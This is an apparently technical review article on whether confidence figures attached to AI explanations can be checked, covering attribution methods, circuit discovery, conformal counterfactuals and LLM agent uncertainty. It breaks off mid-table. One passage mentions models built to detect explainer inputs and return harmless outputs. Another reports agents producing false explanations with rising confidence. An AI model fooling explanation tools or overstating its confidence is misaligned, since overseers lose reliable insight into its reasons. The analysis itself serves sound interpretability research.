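To check the calibration of the confidence figures attached to the reasons for the delivery robot's ten stops, engineers would need to know which reasons were the true causes. Neither camera footage nor a safety review records why the planning software stopped the robot.

Engineers therefore need a substitute for the missing right answer. The easiest to get is the answer the same method would give with unlimited samples, which Slack and colleagues approximated with 10,000 altered copies of the input. They called the results the true feature importances, but defined these as the best linear fit to the model. This check can reveal errors caused by using too few samples, but a method can pass it and still measure the wrong thing.

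Engineers can also test a method on a system whose true reasons they know in advance, as in the secret-word test or the games with exact Shapley values. The result may not carry over to a robot whose reasons nobody knows. The test also requires them to know what the model does, not only how its training data was made. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, generated 200,000 cases with 100 features and computed the labels from known functions. But if two features usually rise together, a classifier can get the labels right by using either one, so knowing the functions is not enough to tell which one it uses.

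The third option is to change the supposed cause and see whether the action changes, as the researchers did when they removed the traffic cone. This comes closest to testing the reason itself, but the result depends on what replaces the cause.

### A narrow interval around a wrong explanation

Suppose the robot has two identical laser scanners, A and B. Identical scanners should agree, so a fault score is 1 if exactly one of them detects an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Both now detect an obstacle, so the score is 0.

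BayesLIME has to approximate this score with a weighted sum, φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂. If all four combinations of visible and hidden readings are equally common and have equal weight, the best fit gives each scanner an importance of 1/3:

| Visible readings | Fault score | Surrogate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Only B | 1 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Both | 0 | 2/3 | 4/9 |

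A positive importance suggests that hiding a reading would lower the score. In fact, hiding either reading would raise it from 0 to 1, so the explanation has the wrong sign. More copies do not correct this:

| Copies | 95% credible interval for each scanner | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 to 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.315 to 0.352 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.331 to 0.335 | 0.33 |

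The interval shrinks, but the error stays at the squared bias of the linear model. Under Slack and colleagues' check against 10,000 copies, the first interval would count as correct because it contains 0.333.

A very different score can also produce the same importances. If the score were 1 only when both scanners detected an obstacle, the best fit would again give each scanner 1/3. The average error would be 1/12 instead of 1/3, so an operator would have to check the error of the fit to notice any difference. Adding a constant term to the surrogate would give both scanners in the first example an importance of zero, even though they alone determine the score.

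Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture highly non-linear behaviour. They also expect it to share LIME's vulnerability to models designed to deceive explainers. Such a model can detect the altered copies and give harmless outputs for them, which would produce a narrow interval around a false explanation.

### Uncertainty near a winding decision boundary

Hill and colleagues address part of this problem with GPEC, which relies on distances along the model's decision boundary. Most inputs do not lie on the boundary, so GPEC samples many points that do. It then calculates the similarity of two inputs by averaging the similarities between these boundary points, giving more weight to points near each input.

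GPEC then combines this similarity with the explainer's own estimation error. With only one known explanation, and similarities scaled so that an input has a similarity of 1 with itself, the uncertainty of a new explanation is

1 − k²/(1 + σ²)

where k is the similarity between the two inputs and σ² is the variance of the known explanation. If k is 0.9 and σ² is 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.26. It rises to 0.92 if a winding boundary reduces k to 0.3, and to 0.46 if k stays at 0.9 but σ² increases to 0.5.

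To test GPEC, Hill and colleagues built a classifier whose boundary oscillates rapidly in the middle of the input range and is smoother towards the edges. GPEC's uncertainty was highest in the middle, while the uncertainty from BayesLIME, BayesSHAP and CXPlain was almost uniform. In another test, they made models progressively simpler. On the German Credit dataset, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 2.665 to 0.250, while BayesSHAP's barely changed, from 0.019 to 0.018. The methods use different scales, so only the trends can be compared.

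These tests show that GPEC responds to the shape of the boundary, as intended, but not that explanations with high uncertainty are wrong more often. Different explanations for similar inputs may both be correct, as with the two patients. After training, GPEC takes 0.11 seconds to assess 100 explanations of census data, compared with 91 seconds for BayesLIME. It currently works only for classification, so it could assess explanations of a choice between stopping and driving on, but not of a steering angle.

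### Complex models and repeatability

Madaan and colleagues measured how much the order of the features changes between runs of the same explainer. On their scale, 0 means every run gives the same order, and random importances scored 0.987. For a diabetes dataset, LIME scored 0.160 and BayesLIME 0.862. Another common measure of agreement reversed the order of the two methods, with LIME at 0.661 and BayesLIME at 0.473. An operator who sees "explanation uncertainty: 0.5" would therefore need to know which measure produced it.

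They also report that LIME's explanations become less repeatable as the underlying model becomes more complex. They measured complexity by counting the points on the decision boundary whose distance from an input was within 5% of the nearest point's distance. The count averaged 3.67 for logistic regression, a simple linear model, and 29.8 for a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Across five models, the correlation between this count and LIME's uncertainty was 0.836.

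The finding rests on only five models, and Hill and colleagues' results qualify it. When they simplified models for tabular data, the uncertainty from BayesLIME and BayesSHAP mostly stayed flat. However, the two studies measured different things, and a credible interval from one run does not necessarily reflect changes in feature order between runs.

Distance to the boundary can also help predict whether an explanation will be repeatable. Madaan and colleagues classified a case as stable if the second-nearest boundary point was at least 5% further away than the nearest. Of the cases they classified as stable, 89.2% were stable, and they correctly identified 95.1% of all stable cases. But repeatable explanations can still be wrong, as the fault score's explanations would be with enough copies.

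### Explanations that fail to respond to noise

If mud makes a robot's camera readings noisy, its explanations should usually vary more. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, calculate how much an explanation changes when the input or the model's parameters change. For input noise with variance σ², they approximate the variance of the explanation as

σ² × J × Jᵀ

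J is a table showing how much a small change in each input changes each number in the explanation. The test adds random noise to the inputs many times, recomputes the explanation each time, and compares the actual variation with the forecast.

Suppose the robot's score for "stop" is 3x near the current sensor reading x, and the noise in x has a standard deviation of 0.1. A method called Saliency uses the slope as its explanation. The slope stays at 3, so J is 0 and the explanation has no spread. GradientInput multiplies the slope by the reading, so its explanation is 3x, J is 3, and the same noise gives the explanation a standard deviation of 0.3.

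Chiaburu and colleagues tested five attribution methods on handwritten digits and car fuel consumption data. On the car data, Saliency and Guided Backpropagation did not respond to small amounts of input noise. On the digits, the explanations from all four gradient-based methods varied strongly even with tiny noise, and reducing the noise further did not make them more stable. Occlusion, which hides parts of the input, behaved as forecast on both datasets.

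Both failures could mislead an operator. A spread of zero looks like certainty but may only mean that the slope is constant. In the opposite failure, a change too small to see could rearrange the highlighted parts of an image. Comparing the forecast with the actual variation would reveal the second failure but not the first, because in the first both are zero.

All five methods responded as predicted when the researchers changed the weights in the model's final layer, but the researchers changed no other weights and averaged the results over only ten cases per dataset. Even a perfect match with the predictions would show only that the explanation passes on noise correctly, not that the highlighted inputs caused the output.

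### Changing the supposed cause inside the model

Circuit discovery tests causes more directly. A circuit is a set of internal parts that researchers believe to be responsible for a behaviour. To find one, they run a model on an input x and replace the value of one internal connection with the value it has for an altered input x′. The importance of the connection is

output with the replaced value − original output

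Suppose an agent's score for "stop" is 0.9 when a van is visible, and drops to 0.3 when the value of one connection is replaced with its value for an image of an empty road. The effect of the replacement is −0.6. Researchers can calculate this effect exactly for a fixed pair of images, without using a surrogate.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that even these exact effects vary considerably between inputs. In the small language model GPT-2, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its average. A faster approximation increased the standard deviation, often to more than the average. An exact effect is still correct for the decision it was measured on, but an engineer can't assume that it will be similar for the next one.

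The variation also affects which circuit researchers find. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from each dataset and repeated the search on each sample. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was 0.561. At that overlap, two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 before calling a circuit stable.

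The choice of settings can matter even more. For a Llama model that had to name a later year than the one in the prompt, one set of settings produced a circuit with 28 connections and another produced one with 10. The circuits shared only three connections, yet their answers differed from the full model's in 19% and 20% of cases. Testing how well each circuit reproduces the model's answers would therefore not show which is the better explanation.

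One possible reason for the instability is that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, so even unlimited data could not single one out. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this from instability due to small samples or approximations, which better methods could reduce, but their results are consistent with both causes.

The choice of replacement also affects what the test measures. Replacing the van with an empty road tests something different from replacing it with a grey rectangle, which the model may never have seen in training. Removing one input at a time can also miss redundant causes. If the robot stops whenever either its camera or its laser scanner detects an obstacle, and both do, it will still stop when one detection is removed and will drive on only when both are.

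In a closed loop, engineers can replay one decision from a recorded input, but not what would have followed a different decision. If the robot had driven on, its next observations would have differed from those in the recording. A simulator can supply the missing observations, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

### What Ensured explanations guarantee

Other methods offer mathematical guarantees about predictions rather than causes. Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary (2024), in *Ensured*, look for changes to an input that would make the model's prediction more certain. In one example, reducing the chlorides in a wine from 0.06 to below 0.04 raised the probability of the predicted class and narrowed its uncertainty.

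They calibrate each prediction twice, once on the assumption that the correct answer is "yes" and once on the assumption that it is "no". One of the two resulting probabilities is perfectly calibrated, but nobody knows which. The gap between them measures the epistemic uncertainty, and the displayed probability is

high / (1 − low + high)

For a low value of 0.6 and a high value of 0.8, this gives a probability of 0.67. If cleaning the robot's camera changed the values to 0.78 and 0.82, the probability would rise to 0.79 and the gap between the values would shrink from 0.20 to 0.04. An explanation that recommended cleaning the camera would be an ensured explanation.

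The method also gives a range for a feature's importance, which is the original probability minus the probability after the feature changes. If the robot's original probability for "stop is correct" is 0.67, and the two values without the van are 0.2 and 0.3, the importance of the van is between 0.37 and 0.47. This range reflects doubt about the correct answer in a scene without the van, but it is easy to misread as doubt about whether the van caused the stop.

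In their experiments, Löfström and colleagues counted and ranked the possible changes. With 500 calibration cases, the method found about 15 single-feature changes per wine, of which about six reduced the uncertainty. They did not test whether changing a real wine in these ways would have the predicted effect.

### Why searching for a counterfactual breaks exchangeability

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different answer. For example, the robot would have driven on if the van had been half a metre further to the left. Engineers can check this by running the robot's software on the altered input, but that test doesn't show whether driving on would have been correct.

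*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to address this uncertainty. The method lists every answer whose fit with the model's output passes a threshold set by earlier cases. With a 10% error limit, the list contains the correct answer for at least 90% of new cases on average. CONFEX then looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the list contain only the desired answer, such as "drive on".

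The 90% guarantee depends on the same exchangeability assumption as Li and Huai's guarantee for word lists. A search violates this assumption because it selects a case for its properties. Suppose 1,000 altered scenes would give the list "drive on", which is wrong for 20 of them. If a scene were picked at random, the answer would be wrong 2% of the time. But if those 20 are the closest to the original scene, a search for the smallest change will always return one of them.

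CONFEX addresses this by setting a separate threshold for each area of the input space. Its first version calculates the threshold from the known cases within a chosen distance of the altered input, plus one imaginary case with an infinitely bad score. With n known cases nearby, the imaginary case has a share of 1/(n + 1). If that share exceeds the error limit, the threshold becomes infinite and every answer passes, so the search has to reject the input. A 10% error limit therefore requires at least nine known cases nearby, and a 1% limit requires at least 99. This keeps the search away from areas without data, where a model can be confidently wrong.

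The first version is slow, so Bilkhoo and colleagues developed another that divides the input space into small regions in advance. Its guarantee holds on average within each region. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the search could still select an unusual case from a region. A guarantee for every individual input is impossible with continuous data unless researchers make further assumptions.

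Testing this required counterfactuals (altered inputs) with known correct answers, so they were chosen from real test cases instead of being invented. The version with a single threshold missed its target, while the regional version reached it or came close when the regions were small. On housing data, the regional version's counterfactuals were also more realistic, with a plausibility score of 0.72 versus 0.36, but they were about seven times as far from the original input.

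### What partial checks allow an operator to believe

None of these checks can confirm the statement "80% sure that this was the reason". Supporters of uncertainty estimates can reply that a partial check is still useful because it can expose a bad explanation. An operator who learns that a second run would reverse the order of the van and the shadow has good grounds to ignore that order, even without knowing the true cause. A successful check justifies a more limited belief:

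| Successful check | What the operator may believe |
|---|---|
| A narrow BayesLIME interval | Another run would give similar importances |
| A small surrogate error | The weighted sum describes the model well on altered copies of this input |
| Low uncertainty from GPEC | Similar situations would probably have similar explanations |
| Variation that follows the forecast of Chiaburu and colleagues | The explanation's spread reflects the noise that the researchers tested |
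| Correct answers on a system with known reasons | The method can find the reasons in systems of that kind |
| A changed decision after replacing the supposed cause | The software depended on that cause in this case, compared with that replacement |
| A narrow gap in an ensured explanation | The model's probability for the predicted answer is fairly certain, for cases like those used in calibration |
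| A counterfactual from CONFEX | The stated answer would probably be correct for the altered scene |

Engineers could also make a confidence figure easier to check by attaching it to a narrower statement, such as "80% sure that the planner would have chosen to drive on without the van". They could remove the van from the recorded input, rerun the planner and see whether it chooses to drive on. Across 100 stops with the same stated confidence, about 80 of the statements should prove correct, with a standard error of four percentage points. The engineers would have to decide in advance what replaces the van, and the result would cover only the planner, not the bumper sensor.

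## Whether doubt about the explanation follows doubt about the decision

The reason for a robot's action is hard to check, but the robot can estimate how uncertain the action is before it moves. If both kinds of doubt always rose and fell together, a display could flag a reason as doubtful whenever the decision was uncertain. But all four combinations are possible:

| | Sure of the reason | Unsure of the reason |
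|---|---|---|
| **Sure of the decision** | A wall blocks the pavement, and the planner reacts only to the wall | A van blocks the pavement, and either the camera or the laser scanner may have triggered the stop |
| **Unsure of the decision** | The gap beside a van is about as wide as the robot, and the planner's score depends only on that gap | An unfamiliar machine stands in fog, and the robot's models disagree about what it is |

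A warning based on decision uncertainty would miss the top right case and raise a false alarm in the bottom left one. The stop for the cyclist is a top right case, because the car was clearly right to stop but the display showed no reason for it.

### Two linear counterexamples

A controller that adds up two inputs is enough to show that neither doubt implies the other. Let the score for "stop" be

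s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the camera and the laser scanner detect an obstacle. Both do, so the attributions are simply w₁ and w₂. Engineers have estimated each weight as 2, with a variance of 1. The covariance of the weights is −0.95, because the two sensors nearly always agreed in the data. Such data fix the sum of the weights but not how it divides between the sensors. The variance of the score is

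1 + 1 + 2 × (−0.95) = 0.1

The score is therefore 4 with a standard deviation of 0.32, while each attribution is 2 with a standard deviation of 1. A logistic policy, which stops with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), would stop about 98% of the time. This probability ranges from 97% to 99% over the 95% range of the score. But the camera's contribution could be anywhere from 0.04 to 3.96, so the engineers can't tell which sensor mattered more.

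This doubt disappears if the engineers can read the weights of the controller that made the decision. The example applies to a system that they can only observe from outside, or to a surrogate fitted to copies in which the two readings are usually hidden together.

For the reverse case, suppose the engineers know the weights are exactly 2 and −2. The first input is now a van ahead and the second is a clear gap beside it. The attributions are exact, but the score is 0, so the policy stops half the time. The attributions explain why the decision was close, but not why the robot stopped this time, because they would have been the same if it had driven on.

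When attributions add up to the score, doubt about the score implies some doubt about the attributions, because the standard deviation of the score can't exceed the sum of theirs. If the score has a standard deviation of 1 and there are two attributions, at least one of them must have a standard deviation of 0.5 or more. However, the attributions can be uncertain even when the score is precise. In the second example, the score is known exactly and the only doubt is about which action the policy will take.

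### Why unfamiliar inputs can disturb both

The strongest reason to expect doubt about the explanation to follow doubt about the decision is that unfamiliar inputs affect both. Where training data is sparse, a model's decision boundary is poorly determined. Similar models then give different answers, and a small change in the input can change which features matter.

This argument applies to epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes a common way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty using an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, and the epistemic part is the rest.

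If one model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the epistemic part is 0.53 bits. If both models give 0.5, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric. The controller with weights of 2 and −2 is an example of the second case, so a warning based on epistemic uncertainty would correctly not flag its attributions as unreliable.

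### What the uncertainty gating experiments measured

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) proposes using epistemic uncertainty to decide whether to compute an explanation. The gate could skip the explanation for an uncertain prediction or send it to a more thorough method. Skipping saves computing time because estimating uncertainty takes little computation. In one of the paper's examples, the estimate takes 50 runs of a neural network and a LIME explanation takes 5,000, so skipping half the explanations would reduce the total computation to 51% of that needed to explain every prediction.

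The experiments cover five types of model on four tabular datasets (wine, beans, rice and proteins), plus a network that classifies photographs of tomato leaves. On the tabular data, the researchers added noise to each input and compared the order of the features before and after. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. A value of 0.7 means 85% of the pairs kept their order.

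The main result is a strong negative correlation between uncertainty and stability across noise levels, rather than across individual cases. The researchers averaged both measures over up to 100 cases at each noise level, then correlated the averages. For the leaf photographs, the rank correlation was −1.0 across seven levels. That could happen even if noise affected every photograph equally, in which case uncertainty could not identify which photographs had unstable explanations. One type of deliberate attack had only three levels, so a perfect negative correlation would occur by chance one time in six.

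In a separate test, Mikriukov and colleagues compared cases by sorting the wine, bean and rice data into three groups by the uncertainty of a random forest's predictions and taking 50 cases from each group. SHAP explanations were most stable in the low-uncertainty group, slightly less stable in the middle group and much less stable in the high-uncertainty group. The order was the same for all three datasets and all three noise levels. This is good evidence that, for single predictions, doubt about the explanation tends to rise with doubt about the decision.

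They also tested the gate on a mixture of ten noise levels, counting an explanation as stable if τ was at least 0.7. These are the results of dropping the more uncertain half of the cases, with the first column calculated from their precision and recall figures:

| Dataset | Stable without the gate | Stable among those kept | Stable explanations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 73.5% | 43% |
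| Beans | 81% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 43% |

The gate worked very well for beans and rice, although some of the gain may come from separating noisier inputs from cleaner ones. It helped much less for wine, and it failed with a neural network and LIME, where dropping the more uncertain half of the wine cases slightly reduced average stability, from 0.747 to 0.725. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the weak results for wine to noise in the quality ratings, which leaves the model with similar uncertainty for most cases.

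A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful, so the researchers also replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the model's output changed. It changed much more for predictions with low uncertainty, which they interpret as a sign that the explanations of those predictions were more faithful.

How far the score moves is a poor measure of an explanation's faithfulness. For example, one case might have attributions of 4 and 1, and another 0.4 and 0.1. If both explanations are exact, removing the top feature moves the first score by 4 and the second by 0.4. The test would rate the first explanation as far more faithful, although both predicted the change perfectly. Comparing the predicted change with the actual one would avoid this problem.

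In another test, they added columns of random noise to the data and retrained the models. Explanations of uncertain predictions gave more importance to the noise columns. But if the model did use those columns, an explanation that gives them importance is faithful, and the flaw is in the model.

Skipping explanations has a drawback for operators, because the gate would remove the explanation when the decision is most uncertain. For a supervised robot, sending those cases to a more thorough method makes more sense, if the robot can wait for the result.

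### What the work on counterfactuals measured

Sokol and colleagues instead use uncertainty to construct counterfactual explanations. Their method changes an input step by step until the model gives the desired answer with high probability. It also moves towards inputs with low epistemic uncertainty, which resemble the training data, and away from regions where the classes overlap. A counterfactual for the delivery robot would describe a scene like those in its training data, in which the robot would very probably drive on.

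They tested two versions on nine tabular datasets against four existing methods, using ensembles of 20 neural networks. The version based only on uncertainty did better overall at reaching the desired answer and at producing examples that are easy to tell apart from the other class, but it did poorly on measures such as similarity to the original input. Adding a penalty for distance largely corrected this but made the first two qualities somewhat worse.

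These results show that uncertainty is useful for building counterfactuals. None of the six measures compares doubt about an explanation with doubt about the original decision. In their review of earlier work, Sokol and colleagues warn that an explanation's uncertainty may not be directly linked to the model's, and that the model may not output probabilities. They add that common definitions mix variation caused by the model with variation caused by the explainer.

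A robot can also be confident in its decision but unsure of a counterfactual explanation for it. For example, it may be 99% sure that it should stop for the van in front of it. But the explanation "I would have driven on if the van had been half a metre further left" depends on what the robot would do in a different scene, and it may be very unsure about that.

A model can also give actions and reasons separate uncertainties. Ling, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles*, do this for four driving actions and 21 reasons, such as a red light or an obstacle. For each one, the network estimates the amount of evidence for and against, and the uncertainty is

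2 / (2 + total evidence)

The uncertainty is 1 with no evidence and 0.4 with three units of evidence. The network could have plenty of evidence for "stop" but little for any particular reason, or the reverse. But it learned the reasons from people's labels for single photographs, so its uncertainty about "obstacle", like CW-Net's percentages, concerns the detection, not the cause of the action.

### Twenty reasons in a row

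A robot on a delivery gives many reasons, and an operator may want to know whether all of them were right. If 20 reasons are each correct with probability 0.95, and their errors are independent, the chance that all are correct is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

Errors in a loop are rarely independent, because the same dirty lens or missing concept can affect many steps. Suppose the camera is clean on 90% of deliveries, when each reason is correct 99% of the time, and dirty on the other 10%, when each is correct 59% of the time. The average is still 95%, but the pattern of errors changes:

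| Errors | All 20 correct | At least 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 0.3% |
| Dirty camera on one delivery in ten | 74% | 10% |
| All right or all wrong together | 95% | 5% |

Every row averages one false reason per delivery. Correlation between errors makes both perfect and very bad deliveries more likely. If errors were instead spread evenly, so that every delivery had exactly one, no delivery would be perfect. The 95% figure alone is therefore a poor guide to a whole run.

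Correlation also makes calibration harder to check. For 100 independent statements made at 80% confidence, the standard error of the measured accuracy is four percentage points. It rises to 13 if the correctness of any two statements has a correlation of 0.1. A hundred reasons collected in one afternoon may therefore be less informative about calibration than ten collected in different weeks.

### How actions and overrides change the evidence

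Errors in decisions and explanations spread differently when each action affects the system's next input. If a robot turns left because of a false detection, its later inputs come from a different street. If a separate method computes the explanation only for display, a false reason has no effect on the next input unless the operator acts on it. Doubt about the decision can also disappear while the earlier mistake remains. After the wrong turn, the robot may encounter a van, correctly decide to stop, and correctly identify the van as the reason, with no uncertainty about either. The display would then show no doubt, although the robot should not be on that street.

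An override can remove the evidence that would have tested the explanation. If the van drives away and the robot then sets off, that supports the claim that the van caused the stop. If the operator steers around the van first, nobody learns what the robot would have done. When operators intervene mainly because a reason looks doubtful, the explanations that get tested are mostly the convincing ones. Calibration measured on those may not hold for the rest, and the selection also breaks the exchangeability that conformal guarantees assume. Occasionally an override does provide a test, as when the safety driver moved the car away from the parked vehicles and the car then drove off by itself.

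### Unsteady drones and unsafe flights

Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, studied decision uncertainty in a simulated drone as it tried to fly past two box-shaped obstacles. They define it as the likelihood that the control software gives inconsistent, unsteady or contradictory movement commands within a short time. This is a visible symptom of doubt, so software that confidently chooses the wrong route would count as certain.

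Three of the researchers labelled each flight as safe or unsafe and as certain or uncertain, and the majority decided. A flight was unsafe if the drone came within a metre of an obstacle, or within three metres on a path with a high risk of collision. The counts for two sets of flights were:

| | First set (189 flights) | Second set (542 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and unsafe | 16 | 123 |
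| Uncertain but safe | 16 | 43 |
| Certain but unsafe | 9 | 15 |
| Certain and safe | 148 | 361 |

In the first set, 50% of uncertain flights were unsafe, compared with 6% of certain ones. In the second, the figures were 74% and 4%. Unsteady commands are therefore a strong warning sign, but 36% of the unsafe flights in the first set and 11% in the second showed no clear uncertainty. In some of these, the drone flew steadily into a space that was too narrow.

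The link may look stronger than it is. The same people assigned both labels from the same plots of each flight path, and the definition of decision uncertainty lists crashing as a possible symptom. The researchers also used a search program to place the obstacles where they would cause trouble, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary flights.

Khatiri and colleagues also built an automatic detector that uses only the drone's commanded heading. It is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data and makes larger errors on unusual data. On average, its first warning came 50 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle in the first set, and 42 seconds before in the second. It detected unsteady commands with a precision of at least 90%. It was worse at predicting danger, and 17 of its 30 alarms in the first set were for safe flights.

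The study did not measure explanations. A drone that turns left and then right might have a faithful reason for each command, such as a gap that seemed wider from each new angle. Its unsteadiness would then suggest a difficult decision and give an operator no cause to doubt the reasons.

### Uncertainty over a whole run

Agents built on language models face a similar problem over many steps of text. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, define uncertainty for a whole run, including the agent's actions and what it observes after each one. If entropy is the measure, the total is

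U(run) = U(task and first request) + the sum over all steps of [U(action) + U(observation)]

The chain rule for entropy splits the uncertainty of a sequence into the uncertainty of each part given the earlier ones. Here, the parts are the uncertainty of each action given everything the agent knows at that point, and the uncertainty of each observation given the action and the state of the environment.

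The total uncertainty can be the same whether an agent guesses or asks for the information it needs. For example, an agent may have to deliver a parcel to one of four equally likely doors. If it guesses, its action has 2 bits of uncertainty and it succeeds a quarter of the time. If it asks the customer first, the customer's answer has 2 bits and the action that follows has none, so it always succeeds. Both totals are 2 bits. Oh and colleagues want a measure that is lower for successful runs, and they argue that it must account for what the agent learns by asking. In this example, the average uncertainty of the agent's actions is lower when it asks, but in general such averages ignore whether an action gathered information.

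They tested existing measures on τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks with a simulated user. These are the AUROC values for predicting whether a run succeeds or fails:

| Agent and task | Token probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

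Most of these values are not much better than chance. The value in the last row is also imprecise, because that agent completed 96.5% of its tasks and had few failures. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than towards the end of successful ones. An operator who watched it fall could wrongly conclude that the agent had solved the problem.

Only four of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed evaluate every turn, so it is usually impossible to check which step went wrong. Testing whether doubt about a particular action matches doubt about its stated reason would require turn-level labels for both.

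A confidence figure can also change its meaning during a run. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, recommend recording what each figure is about, what it is for, whose uncertainty it expresses and who uses it. If a robot's planner stores only "80%" from the vehicle detector, the display could later present it as confidence in the decision and in the explanation. The three figures would then agree only because they are copies of the same number.

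### Carrying doubts forward in memory

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), an agent's language model writes an action, a confidence between 0 and 1 and an explanation of its doubts at each step. The agent stores all three in its memory with the observation, so that its stated doubts can influence later steps.

If the confidence is below a threshold, usually 0.85, the agent reconsiders before acting. It gives its explanation back to the model, prompts it to address the concerns and generates three new proposals. The score of an action is the sum of the confidences of the proposals for it, divided by three. If two proposals are to open a drawer, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and one is to go to the desk, with 0.95, the scores are 0.53 and 0.32. The agent opens the drawer, although the proposal to go to the desk had the highest confidence.

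The paper estimates the chance that a run is still free of serious errors by multiplying the confidences of its steps. Twenty steps at 0.95 again give 36%. The steps need not be independent, provided that each confidence is the chance that the step is correct given that all earlier ones were. In the dirty camera example, this conditional chance starts at 95% and rises to 96.5% after one correct reason, because a correct reason makes a clean camera more likely. Multiplying all 20 conditional chances gives the 74% in the table. However, the formula assumes that an agent can't recover from an error, which is too pessimistic for one that opens the wrong drawer and then tries another.

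The researchers tested the method on 140 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation in which each action changes what the agent observes next. The ECE and AUROC use the agent's confidence at the last step:

| Version | ECE | AUROC | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 0.306 | 0.913 | 63.6% |
| With stored doubts | 0.109 | 0.963 | 65.7% |
| With reconsideration | 0.205 | 0.958 | 72.9% |
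| With both | 0.174 | 0.968 | 74.3% |

Storing doubts made the agent's confidence much better calibrated, but the agent completed only three more tasks. Most of the improvement in success came from reconsidering. The pattern was similar on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where storing doubts alone raised success from 29.3% to 31.4% and adding reconsidering raised it to 42.9%.

The AUROC values are far higher than those of Oh and colleagues, probably in part because an agent at its last step can often see whether it has finished the task. When Zhang and colleagues used the lowest confidence during the run instead of the last-step confidence, the standard agent's AUROC on ALFWorld fell to 0.667. Last-step confidence also comes too late for an operator who needs time to intervene.

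Of the 140 tasks, the full method completed 20 that the standard agent had failed, but it failed five that the standard agent had completed. In one of those five, the agent had correctly identified a pen, but with low confidence. While reconsidering, it raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil, walked away and ran out of steps. In some other failed runs, reconsidering instead produced a plausible but false explanation, and confidence rose sharply, for example from 0.5 to 0.9. Zhang and colleagues call this delusional confirmation. Confidence rose more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because successful runs started with high confidence.

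Here a false explanation can directly affect later actions, unlike one that is only displayed. But the experiment doesn't show that the stated doubts caused the agent's uncertainty. An explanation such as "I am not sure this is a pen" could help just by making the agent check again. The memory holds both the confidence figure and the explanation, so the results also don't show which of them improved the calibration. Replacing the stored explanations with ones from unrelated tasks would help answer both questions.

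### Which links researchers have measured in a loop

These studies measured different links, and only some did so in a system whose actions changed its next input:

| Link | Setting |
|---|---|
| Uncertain predictions have less stable explanations | Single predictions |
| Unsteady commands precede unsafe flight | Simulated drone in a loop |
| An agent's confidence predicts whether it succeeds | Simulated tasks in a loop |
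| Stored doubts improve calibration and slightly improve success | Simulated tasks in a loop |
| Uncertain actions have false reasons more often | Inferred for a loop from single predictions |

Decision uncertainty can warn an operator about a wrong explanation only if explanations are wrong more often when the robot is unsure of its decision. Engineers could test this in a simulator by recording the robot's decision uncertainty at every stop, then rerunning the planner without the stated cause to see whether the robot still stops. They would need to allow for redundant causes, because a robot with two sufficient reasons to stop will still stop when one is removed.

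Suppose they did this for 200 stops and found the following:

| | Stops | False reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sure of the decision | 150 | 15 |
| Unsure of the decision | 50 | 20 |

False reasons would be four times as common when the decision was uncertain, so doubt about the explanation would clearly be related to doubt about the decision. An operator who checked reasons only for uncertain decisions would find 20 of the 35 false ones with a quarter of the checking. The other 15 would come with decisions the robot was sure about, so the operator would have no warning of them.

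## Whether operators rely on a system more wisely when its doubt is shown

A warning that a decision or an explanation may be wrong is useful only if it helps the operator let the robot continue when it is right and stop it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested many displays of uncertainty on people, but most showed a system's confidence in its decision or answer. Apart from the wine experiment, in which some participants saw ± figures on the attributions, hardly any study has shown people how uncertain an explanation was and then measured their decisions.

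### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose operators judge 100 stops by the delivery robot, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. One group sees only the reason for each stop, and another group also sees a confidence figure. These results are invented:

| | Reason only | Reason and confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.8 |
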